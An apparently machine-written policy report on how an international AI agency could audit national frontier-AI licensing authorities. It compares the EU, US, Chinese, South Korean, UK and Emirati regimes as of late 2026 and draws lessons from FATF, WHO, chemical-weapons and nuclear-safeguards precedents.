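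Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbour in 2016 and included an ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints about American surveillance. In July 2020 the court struck it down too, because US law didn't limit the surveillance to what was strictly necessary and the ombudsperson lacked independence and couldn't give the intelligence agencies binding orders. A third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, took effect in 2023. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

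The Commission had therefore approved two inadequate arrangements, one of which lasted 15 years. It had strong commercial reasons to approve them, since thousands of companies relied on sending data across the Atlantic. An AI agency would face similar pressure, and it would not automatically have a court to correct its mistakes. The founding treaty could create a review panel, which should hear complaints from private citizens and researchers as well as governments. If only governments could complain, a certificate that suited all of them might go unchallenged.

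The court's rulings also took effect at once, so companies had to quickly find another legal basis for their transfers. An AI review panel could give a state a few months to fix a fault, unless the state had let a dangerous training run go ahead.

Recognition between states would be a cumbersome replacement for an agency. If 20 states each assessed the other 19, they would need 380 assessments, whereas an agency would need 20. Also, if Lorvania recognises Marovia, and Marovia recognises a country with no real licensing authority, a model trained in that country could reach Lorvania through Marovia. And a state that judges others by its own law doesn't have to submit to judgement itself. American critics of the Schrems rulings complained that EU law puts few limits on surveillance by the EU's own members, because it mostly leaves national security to them.

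Recognition works better when it lets authorities that an agency has already checked share work. In November 2025, Zambia approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, after 12 working days of review, because it could draw on assessments by regulators that WHO had listed. Under WHO's guidance, a regulator that relies on another's assessment is still responsible for its own decision. Lorvania could likewise accept Marovia's tests of a model and still refuse to let it in.

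### What would the auditors ask?

WHO's way of checking a regulator's independence is a good pattern for AI. Assessors ask for organisational charts and the documents that define each body's mission, then check that the regulator doesn't make or distribute the products it regulates, or answer to anyone who does. For example, WHO says a manufacturer's laboratory may not carry out tests on the regulator's behalf.

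An AI agency could ask questions like these:

| Question for the national authority | Evidence that would answer it | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Can it refuse a training run without the consent of a ministry that promotes the AI industry? | The statute, the budget rules and the signatures on recent decisions | A mission statement that promises independence |
| Does it know about every run above the compute threshold? | Its records, compared with chip sales, electricity use and data centres' reports | A list supplied by the developers |
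| Can its staff find a serious fault in a safety case? | An exercise with planted faults, which the auditors watch | Staff CVs and a training manual |
| Can it stop a run the same day? | Data centre logs from a real order or an unannounced drill | A legal power that nobody has tried to use |
| Does it act on incidents? | Dated files, compared with press reports and accounts from developers' staff | A low number of reported incidents |
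| Do penalties change what developers do? | Inspection reports from before and after a penalty | The maximum fine in the statute |

The exercise with planted faults would probably be the most informative. Auditors could write a safety case for an imaginary model and hide five serious mistakes in it, such as a cybersecurity test that the developer ran with the model's best tools switched off. An authority that finds four of them has competent staff, but one that finds none shouldn't be licensing frontier models, even if its laws are perfect.

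### How the scoring rule decides who passes

Even with good questions, the result can depend on how the agency adds up the answers. Suppose an audit has 50 questions on law and 30 on enforcement, and two states get these results:

| | Law | Enforcement | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 48 of 50 (96%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 58 of 80 (72.5%) |
| State B | 32 of 50 (64%) | 22 of 30 (73%) | 54 of 80 (67.5%) |

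If the pass mark is 70% of all the questions, only A passes. If a state must instead get at least 60% in each part, only B passes.

A state needs 56 satisfactory answers to reach the pooled pass mark. One with perfect laws could reach it by satisfying just six of the 30 enforcement questions. B could reach it by satisfying two more questions about law, perhaps by issuing two regulations that it never applies. Issuing regulations is usually easier than investigating a powerful company, so a government in a hurry would issue the regulations.

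If each part had a minimum score, passing more laws wouldn't help A. It would have to go from 10 satisfactory answers on enforcement to 18, which would mean hiring inspectors and using its powers. The agency could also average the two percentages, so that each part counted equally. B would then score higher than A, 68.7% to 64.7%, but neither would reach 70%.

The floors are the better rule here, but they aren't enough. B fails 18 questions about law, and one of them might be whether the authority can stop a training run. A state should therefore have to pass a few essential questions, whatever it scores on the rest. FATF has a looser version of this rule. It treats six of its 40 recommendations as essential, including those on criminalizing money laundering and requiring banks to report suspicious transactions. A country with unsatisfactory ratings on three of the six can face a special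 review.

Any cut-off also encourages states just below it to dispute their marks. If a state needs 18 satisfactory answers on enforcement to pass, a government with 17 will fight hard over one question. The agency could reduce this by having a second team mark borderline answers without knowing the state's total score.

### Equivalent to what?

Unlike aviation, frontier AI has no settled safety standard, so an agency could find that two authorities had equivalent powers without knowing whether either made good decisions. Suppose Lorvania approves a model that Marovia would have refused, and both authorities have read the evidence carefully and given their reasons. Nobody could yet say with confidence which was right.

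The agency could check how accurate an authority's forecasts are. Before approving a training run, the authority could record what it expects the model to be able to do and how likely it thinks various failures are. After release, auditors would compare those forecasts with what happened. An authority that is repeatedly surprised either needs better staff or should leave a wider margin for error. The comparison wouldn't establish what level of risk is acceptable, which governments would have to decide for themselves.

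Auditors will also have few past decisions to judge. Belfield's estimate of five to ten frontier companies implies that a state with one developer might get two applications a year, or eight in four years. A careful authority that refuses one application in ten on average would still have a 43% chance (0.9^8) of approving all eight. Eight approvals in a row would therefore be only weak evidence that an authority approves everything, so auditors would have to rely more on drills and planted faults.

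Secrecy further limits the evidence. Suppose an authority has 20 case files, four of which show serious failures, and lets auditors read only five chosen at random. The auditors would have a 28% chance of missing all four, or about 4% if they read ten. With so few files, they should read all of them, on the authority's premises and with the companies' technical secrets removed where possible. An AI agency could also adopt FATF's rule that missing evidence counts against the state. The leading AI states have the most secrets and would object, but an exemption for classified files would cover the most important cases.

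Evaluations can also be slow. According to FATF (2026), FATF adopted its current method in February 2022 and began the new round of evaluations in 2024. The first two reports came out in December 2025, almost four years after FATF adopted the method. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* lists reports under the previous method dated from 2014 to 2026.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that an AI organisation will struggle to set standards that keep up with the technology. It cites estimates that the cost of computation for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 over a four-year audit cycle to keep covering models with the same performance. A state that passed its audit in the first year could therefore have an almost useless threshold by the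 fourth.

To update its audits without starting again, WHO numbers changes to the questions separately from changes to the guidance on how to answer them. An AI agency could do the same. It could also order a new audit ahead of schedule whenever a state changed its licensing law, lost a large share of its technical staff or had a serious incident.

### Who should decide?

FATF leaves the judgement largely to peers. Experts from several governments assess a country, and the members then discuss and adopt the report at a plenary meeting. In June 2026 they adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye, but FATF delayed publication until September or October for a review of quality and consistency (FATF, 2026). Peers understand the work, and a regulator may take criticism better from somebody who does the same job. But their own countries will be assessed too, which gives them a reason to be lenient.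 For AI, many of the best-qualified peers would be American or Chinese, and neither government would welcome assessors from the other.

A permanent secretariat would have less reason to judge national systems leniently. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that a secretariat independent of the member states makes an organisation more credible and effective. The secretariat would still depend on those states for money, though. WHO says its department for regulating medical products lost 35 experienced staff during the organisation's upheaval in 2025. An AI agency that lost as many would have little capacity left for audits.

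A council of governments could put more pressure on a powerful state than a secretariat could, but it would also have the most to trade. In March 2022, the American president and the head of the European Commission announced a deal in principle on the third data arrangement and, on the same day, a plan to send more American gas to Europe. The timing doesn't prove that the two were linked, but it shows why outsiders find it hard to trust a judgement about legal equivalence when the people making it are also negotiating about many other issues.

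AI certificates could be worth more than permission to transfer data. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state might have to restrict trade with uncertified countries to be certified itself. This would make a bad audit hard to ignore, but it would also give a government with a failing authority a strong reason to offer major concessions, such as a military base or cheap energy, for a few more council votes.

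The safest arrangement is probably to have auditors judge whether a national system is equivalent, and to let the council decide how long a state that falls short has to improve and what help it gets. The auditors would come from the secretariat, joined by a few peers from states with no obvious stake in the result, and would publish their finding before the council met. The finding would stand unless three-quarters of the council voted against it and gave written reasons.

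The World Trade Organization's dispute rules are stricter, since a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States got around these rules by blocking the appointment of appeal judges, and the appeal body stopped hearing cases in December 2019. An AI agency would need a rule that keeps auditors in their posts until members agree on replacements.

Some flexibility is worth these risks. Countries divide power differently between ministries, courts and regions, so requiring one model of authority would exclude some of them for reasons unrelated to safety. The agency could let each country decide who holds the powers and what the law calls them, as long as somebody can find out about a training run, stop it and punish a developer that carries on. FATF allows similar flexibility. Its assessors may find a country effective despite weak formal compliance,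 perhaps because it uses other measures, but they must justify the decision in detail in their report.

Published reasons would also make favouritism easier to spot. If the agency accepted Marovia's 60-day rule and then rejected the same rule in a poorer country with fewer allies, the poorer country could quote the Marovia decision in its appeal.

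## Which existing national regimes would meet the condition?

As of December 2026, the European Union, the United States and China don't require developers to get permission before starting a large training run, so on a strict reading none of them would meet the condition. South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates wouldn't either. Governments have more control over finished models. China's regulator can keep a chatbot from the public, and the European Commission can order a model off the EU market. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, although it's doubtful that any statute allowed this.

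An auditor could start with five questions about each regime. Does a large training run need prior permission? Can the regulator demand access to a model before release? Can it order a stop? Is it independent of developers? Has it enforced its rules?

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the most complete of the statutes. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Article 52 also requires the developer to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold.

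The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer, and the Commission has no power to refuse. A data centre with 13,000 Nvidia B200 chips could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about ten days. If the developer decided on the run the day it started, the model could exist before the notice was due. Companies usually plan large runs well ahead, so the Commission should hear earlier than that.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases it can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an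 order could remove an OpenAI model from Europe, but it wouldn't stop the company from training another in the United States.

It's less clear whether the Commission can demand access before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can. But the Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer that hasn't announced a European release could argue that the Commission has no right to examine its model yet.

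Lawyers already disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer's hacking incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Under *Article 88*, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Developers don't appoint the office's officials or set its budget. Still, the office is a department of the Commission, not a separate regulator, and it also promotes innovation. It reported on both its enforcement and its innovation work to an advisory forum on 16 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

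So far the AI Office has enforced the rules mostly by requesting information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. The office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. None of this amounts to a fine or a withdrawal, but the powers are only four months old.

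Staffing may become the bigger problem for the EU AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment delays duties for many "high-risk" AI systems, a category based on a system's use, such as recruitment. Some duties now start in December 2027 and others in August 2028. The delay doesn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

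The amendments also expand the AI Office's role. Under the amended *Article 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the office alone supervises certain AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms, with exceptions such as systems used in the administration of justice. Separately, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission must conduct some of its proceedings under the Act. An auditor would want such rules because a company can have a stop order overturned if the regulator did not follow proper procedure.

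### The United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. No compute threshold applies. Under section 3(c), that part of the order cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

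Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials ordered the company to limit foreign access, and it suspended both models, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The department agreed to lift the controls at the start of July, according to *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). The government had shown that it could get a leading model withdrawn almost at once.

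The order was about access to finished models. Export law would be harder to apply to a training run inside the United States with no foreigners involved, and the government has no other routine power to stop such a run.

California and New York have gone further on paper, passing laws that regulate frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

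New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has a similar threshold and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator was to oversee it. Neither state requires permission to train or release a model.

### China, South Korea, the UK and the Emirates

Under interim measures issued in 2023, China requires companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator, before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can hold up the filing until they are satisfied. The James Madison Institute, a free-market American think tank, calls this a licensing regime and says the government has a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say.

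The measures don't apply to a company that develops a model but doesn't offer it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore train a very dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything under them. The regulator is independent of the companies it supervises, though not of the government or the Communist Party.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its implementing decree uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, along with other criteria, to decide which developers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The science ministry can demand documents, inspect companies and order them to stop or correct a violation. But the same ministry promotes the AI industry, the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and officials promised a grace period of at least a year before any fines.

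The UK's AI Security Institute has more expertise than legal power. It had tested more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), but it relies on companies to cooperate. It has no statutory right of access and can't issue stop orders, two of the gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants ministers to fill. The institute is part of a government department that also promotes AI investment.

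The United Arab Emirates has large data centres and few frontier developers. It has an AI minister and a national strategy, but appears to have no general law that requires a licence for a training run. A regulator's independence would also be a problem, since Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both Abu Dhabi's AI council and G42, the country's leading AI company.

In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, provided it met American security and reporting requirements. Running at 40% of the B200's peak speed, that many chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 37 days. The most important permission for computing in the Emirates therefore comes from the US government, and it applies to the chips, not to each training run.

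### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Permission to train? | Access before release? | Stop order? | Independent of developers? | Enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No, but notice above 10^25 FLOP | Uncertain | Yes, for the EU market | Yes, though the Commission also promotes AI | Information requests |
| US federal government | No | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Used in June 2026 on a disputed legal basis | No separate regulator | Two models suspended |
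| California | No | No | No | Yes | Fines possible since January 2026 |
| New York | No | No | No | Yes | Not yet in force |
| China | No | Yes, for public services | Yes, for public services | Yes, but not of government or party | Yes, through filings |
| South Korea | No | Documents and inspections | Yes, for violations | Ministry also promotes AI | Grace period on fines |
| United Kingdom | No | By agreement | No | Department also promotes AI | No powers to enforce |
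| United Arab Emirates | No general requirement | No general power | No general power | Doubtful | No known case |

The thresholds also differ. Kestrin's planned run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would require notice in the EU but fall below the 10^26 threshold used in California, New York and South Korea. The US federal scheme would cover the model only if it scored high enough on the classified cybersecurity tests. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but had weak hacking abilities might not be covered.

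If the agency required a licence only for release, China would come closest in form to meeting the condition, and the EU might qualify if it clarified the Commission's right to examine models before they reach the market. A release-only condition would be much weaker, since AI agents caused some of this year's worst incidents during tests.

### When is notice as good as a licence?

To make its notification duty equivalent to a licence, the EU would need to require notice before training starts, add a waiting period, let the Commission refuse permission, and cover models that a company never intends to sell in Europe. Those are substantial changes, and the EU's latest amendments mostly gave companies more time to comply.

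Notification is still useful because it gives the regulator a list of large models and their developers. California's reports on internal use may cover models that are beyond the EU's reach, because developers must submit them whether or not they plan to release the model. An authority that finds such a report alarming should have the power to act on it.

Incident notification has weaknesses too. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The attack came to light in July, just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which would give it sources other than the developer.

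Belfield expected notification to develop into approval as models became more dangerous, but the United States ended notification before it began controlling releases. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump repealed it in January 2025, and about 17 months later his government was deciding which finished models the public could use. The government can now intervene forcefully at release, but developers no longer have to file the reports that would show it which models are coming.

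### Has the US government created a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary scheme is voluntary only in name. Its author, Adam Conner, notes that on 26 June, after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. Conner thinks OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic, and that the export controls now act as a threat to every developer.

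Think tanks with different politics have made criticisms similar to the progressive centre's. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the arrangement licensing in disguise, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes it as an involuntary preapproval regime. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

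"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the effect of the government's actions, although they consist of only one intervention and one request. The counterargument is that no company has a legal duty to submit its model, and the June order explicitly avoids creating one. OpenAI agreed to a request, and it might have released GPT-5.6 anyway without consequences. But the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier, and few boards would risk the same by refusing.

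The legal basis is much weaker. According to Just Security, the order could not lawfully have made licensing mandatory without an existing statute or a new act of Congress. Export controls provided another route, but they fit poorly, according to an essay from the Harvard Law Review. One theory is that a foreigner who can use a model may receive controlled technology in its answers. But the model hasn't produced those answers yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release.

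The department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items. A Biden administration rule would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

The government's evidence was also thin. According to the Cato Institute, the government relied on verbal evidence and published no expert evaluation, while Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and been assured that it was safe. Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and sent while Anthropic was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued the same month that governments should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

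The United States would be awkward for an international auditor to assess. It has better evidence than any other country that its government can stop a model quickly, but the government can't point to any publicly available criteria. It finalised its framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the United States could find it difficult to take part in joint testing even before anyone discusses a treaty.

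Conner also worries that the president could favour some companies over others, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. The James Madison Institute fears that officials would start to demand concessions in return for approval, which could bring American policy closer to China's.

An agency should not certify a power like this, because a new president could abandon it immediately, a court could strike it down, and developers can't prepare for standards they have never seen. The June intervention might still have been justified. Conner accepts that another administration could legitimately have taken similar action, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

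Congress has several bills to work from, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Mills reports that on 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost a company about $91 million. A board with its own statute would solve much of the legal problem, but it would meet the strict condition only if Congress let it refuse permission for a training run.

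### Whose authority counts in a federation?

California can't join an international agency, and the federal government can't assume that California's law will last. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would set up a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. If the agency certified the United States partly because of California's reporting rules, Congress could remove that part of the basis for the certificate the following year.

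US state laws also leave gaps that matter to other countries. California could fine a developer that failed to report an incident, but neither it nor New York could halt the training run that caused it. It would be fair to count state rules toward the condition only when they cover all the developers concerned and the federal government commits to keeping equivalent rules if it overrides them.

France has an important AI developer, Mistral, but only the European Commission enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. National regulators can ask the Commission to use its powers but can't use them themselves. If the agency insisted that every member have its own national authority, France would fail because it has handed the job to an EU-wide one.

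It makes sense to certify the EU's system once and apply the result to all 27 members. There is a precedent in aviation, where the United States rates a joint authority for six Eastern Caribbean states. Auditors would still need to examine whatever work remains with national governments. According to Gao, only eight EU members had told the Commission their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. The delay has little effect on the supervision of frontier developers, but it suggests that a shared law doesn't guarantee uniform enforcement.

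### Does China's filing system count?

China has the procedures of a licensing authority. Developers prepare documents, test their services and wait before they launch. But the 2023 measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and much of the assessment concerns what a service says to its users. A chatbot could avoid every forbidden political subject and still be good at hacking into a power grid.

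China's system is still worth considering, because a regulator that already tests services before launch could add examinations for cyberattacks and biological weapons more easily than a government with no such process. China has also been widening its rules. The World Internet Conference lists 2026 measures on AI that imitates human interaction and on AI agents. An auditor should look at the questions in the assessment and the skills of the people marking the answers, and give no credit for political censorship.

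The larger gap is before launch, when a licensing authority would need to know about the training run and be able to stop the company from using the model internally. China's government could probably do both, because few Chinese companies would defy a direct order. But that is the same kind of informal power as the American export controls, so accepting only one of them would be inconsistent.

### What a study of 24 countries found

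In a November 2026 study, the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, tried to measure how ready the governments of 24 countries are to deal with frontier AI. The 24 include all those discussed above, with France, Germany and Italy representing the EU. Researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, judging laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and graded each country on every indicator, using a five-grade scale from S (highest) to D (lowest).

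The researchers didn't add up the grades or rank the countries. They treat an S or A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". Grouping the indicators under six headings gives the following shares:

| Area | Grades that were S or A (%) |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51 |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44 |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41 |
| Verification and compliance | 36 |
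| Technical safety and evaluation | 34 |
| Accountability, including open models and supply chains | 27 |

Sixteen of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses. Five had them for controlling deployment, the indicator closest to a licensing requirement. That indicator covers approval, licensing or filing before deployment, along with powers to suspend or withdraw a system and records of their use. Aviation and financial audits show much the same pattern, with governments better at creating institutions than at using them.

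Some of the grades are easier to earn than they sound. An A on laws requires one item from a list that runs from binding national rules down to a pending AI bill, plus one investigation, regulatory meeting or decision about a particular AI product. A pending bill and a privacy regulator's inquiry into a chatbot would be enough. A country can earn an A on coordination and regulation without a regulator that has statutory powers, if it has a coordinating body that publishes its decisions and a record of departments issuing AI rules together.

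None of the study's 130 questions covers permission to start a training run or the regulator's independence from the developers it supervises, and the study sets no compute threshold. A country could therefore earn high grades on all of them and still fail two of the five questions that matter for a licensing authority.

The reliance on public documents also biases the results towards governments that publish a lot. When the researchers found no evidence of an arrangement, they recorded "no", although they acknowledge that it might exist. America's secret framework would earn little credit, however carefully officials applied it.

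The 13 high-income countries did best overall, while the eight upper-middle-income countries did about as well as the poorest group. The poorest group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so a change in one country's grades could shift the comparison considerably.

The study's authorship is also a reason for some caution. Most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions, and Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent are among the organisations that contributed or commented. One of its two leaders was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who also chairs the EU's scientific panel on AI, according to Uuk. Yes-or-no questions leave less room for favouritism than an overall score would, but the choice of questions can still introduce it. The study counts a filing system alongside approval and licensing, so China gets credit for a process that a stricter test might reject.

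## Could a state with little regulatory capacity qualify?

A low-capacity state, one that lacks the staff, money or expertise to supervise frontier AI itself, could qualify if the agency required only a few legal powers and someone else did the technical work. If the agency required a full authority like the one that handled Kestrin's application in Lorvania, most states would fail. Most states also have no frontier developer to license, so they may not need an authority at all.

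### States with no developer

Even if each of Belfield's five to ten frontier companies came from a different country, more than 180 of the UN's 193 members would have none.

The case for requiring the rest to have an authority is that developers and data centres can move. Selmark, another invented state, is an island with cheap electricity, no AI companies and no AI law. If Lorvania suspended Kestrin's training run, Kestrin could send a saved copy of the model to a new data centre in Selmark and finish training there. The run takes 72 days on 20,000 chips, so a parliament that started drafting a law when the chips arrived would not pass it in time.

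Ho and colleagues warn that better algorithms and hardware could eventually put harmful systems within reach of many more people, so more countries would matter. They also say that developers may be unwilling to export powerful AI to countries with unsuitable rules, partly because they fear misuse or theft. A credible law might therefore give Selmark's hospitals and businesses better access.

The argument against the requirement is that most states would pay for an authority with no work to do. If 180 states each hired a tenth of the 160 people that Pour Demain recommended for the EU, they would need nearly 2,900 specialists, and almost all of them would have no applications to review. The good ones would probably leave to work for AI developers, and the rest would get no practice.

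A strict entry condition would also keep the agency's inspectors out of most countries, which could create the safe havens that the condition is meant to prevent.

Much of this conflict disappears if a state's duties depend on how much computing hardware it hosts. If Selmark has no large data centre, it needs to know when somebody plans to build one, and it needs a law that lets it refuse. If there are 20,000 foreign-owned chips on the island, Selmark also needs to be able to enter the building and cut off the electricity. Lorvania can fine Kestrin, but its officials can't do either of those things in Selmark.

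The data-centre licence that Trager and colleagues outline would suit a host state fairly well. Selmark's officials could check an operator's chips and customer records even if they couldn't judge whether a model is dangerous, and they could leave the review of Kestrin's safety case to Lorvania.

Counting data centres isn't enough, though, because a start-up in Selmark could rent chips abroad and train a frontier model without any large computer at home. Selmark should therefore have to declare any company that plans a large training run, wherever the chips are.

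### What chemical weapons law shows

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best test case for a universal requirement. Every party must designate or establish a national authority, even if it has no chemical industry. A state takes on this duty when it joins and doesn't have to fulfil it beforehand.

By July 2025, 192 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had a national authority, according to the *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) from the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Somalia was the exception.

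The figure of 192 is less impressive given that the treaty only requires a national authority to serve as the country's contact point for the OPCW and other parties. One official might be enough. Such an authority counts the same towards the total as Britain's, which handles declarations, inspections and licensing from inside a ministry, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

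Passing the necessary laws is harder. The OPCW tracks seven "initial measures", the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons and no plants to declare. They include a ban on the activities the treaty forbids, penalties for violating the ban, controls on listed chemicals, and criminal law that covers the state's citizens abroad.

| Laws reported to the OPCW | States in 2013 | States in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
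| All initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| Some initial measures | 35 | 36 |
| None | 47 | 27 |

Twenty-eight years after the convention took effect, a third of its parties still lacked the minimum laws or hadn't reported them. The number of parties with all the measures rose by 23 in 12 years. At that pace, the remaining 63 would need another 33 years.

These figures also come from the states' own reports. Only nine of the 27 states with no reported laws answered the OPCW's 2025 request for an update, and some governments say they have no complete overview of their own legislation on the subject. Twenty-five of the 27 have at some point told the OPCW about a draft law, but some drafts have been stuck for years.

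If the convention had required only a designated authority before entry, it would exclude one state today. If it had required all seven measures, it might have excluded 63, or it might have pushed many of them to legislate sooner. The figures don't show which. A country without chemical plants can perhaps go decades without a full law and do little harm, but a company could fill a building in Selmark with chips in a year or two.

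States have done worse at updating their laws. In November 2019, the parties changed Schedule 1, the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals, and the changes bound every party from June 2020. Five years later, the changes had taken effect in the national law of 82 states (43%), including 21 of the 29 in the western group and 13 of the 52 in Africa. An AI agency that lowered its compute threshold would need the change to take effect in weeks.

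Selmark could avoid most of this delay if its law set the licensing threshold at whatever figure the agency currently publishes. Some national laws refer directly to the convention's list in the same way, so they don't need to copy out each new version. If a country's constitution doesn't allow parliament to hand over that decision, the law could let a minister adopt each new figure by decree.

The chemical treaty also requires more of states that have more to control. States with declarable plants must pass additional laws and license any plant that makes Schedule 1 chemicals. An AI agency could similarly require every state to have a contact point and a basic law, and require licensing only in states with large data centres or developers.

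### A lighter duty, and how it went wrong

Nuclear safeguards formally suspend some duties for states with little to inspect. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA verify all its nuclear material. Since the 1970s, states with very little material have been able to sign a small quantities protocol, which puts most of the detailed procedures on hold.

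To stay eligible, a state may hold no more than 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of thorium and one kilogram of "special fissionable material", which covers plutonium and enriched uranium. There is a separate 20-tonne limit for heavily depleted uranium. An IAEA guide for these states explains how to weight the enriched uranium. At 20% enrichment or above, the state multiplies the weight by the enrichment. Below 20%, the formula is:

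counted weight = actual weight × 5 × enrichment²

| Material | Weight that counts as 1 kg |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 1.1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | 5 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4%, typical of power-station fuel | 125 kg |

An AI agency could weight chips by speed in the same way, so that a state couldn't stay under its limit by buying fewer but faster ones.

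States with a protocol still have to report imports and exports of uranium and thorium and keep a system of accounting for their nuclear material. The system can be very modest. According to an IAEA booklet (2011), it can be an authority, an office or simply people the state has formally designated to keep track of the material.

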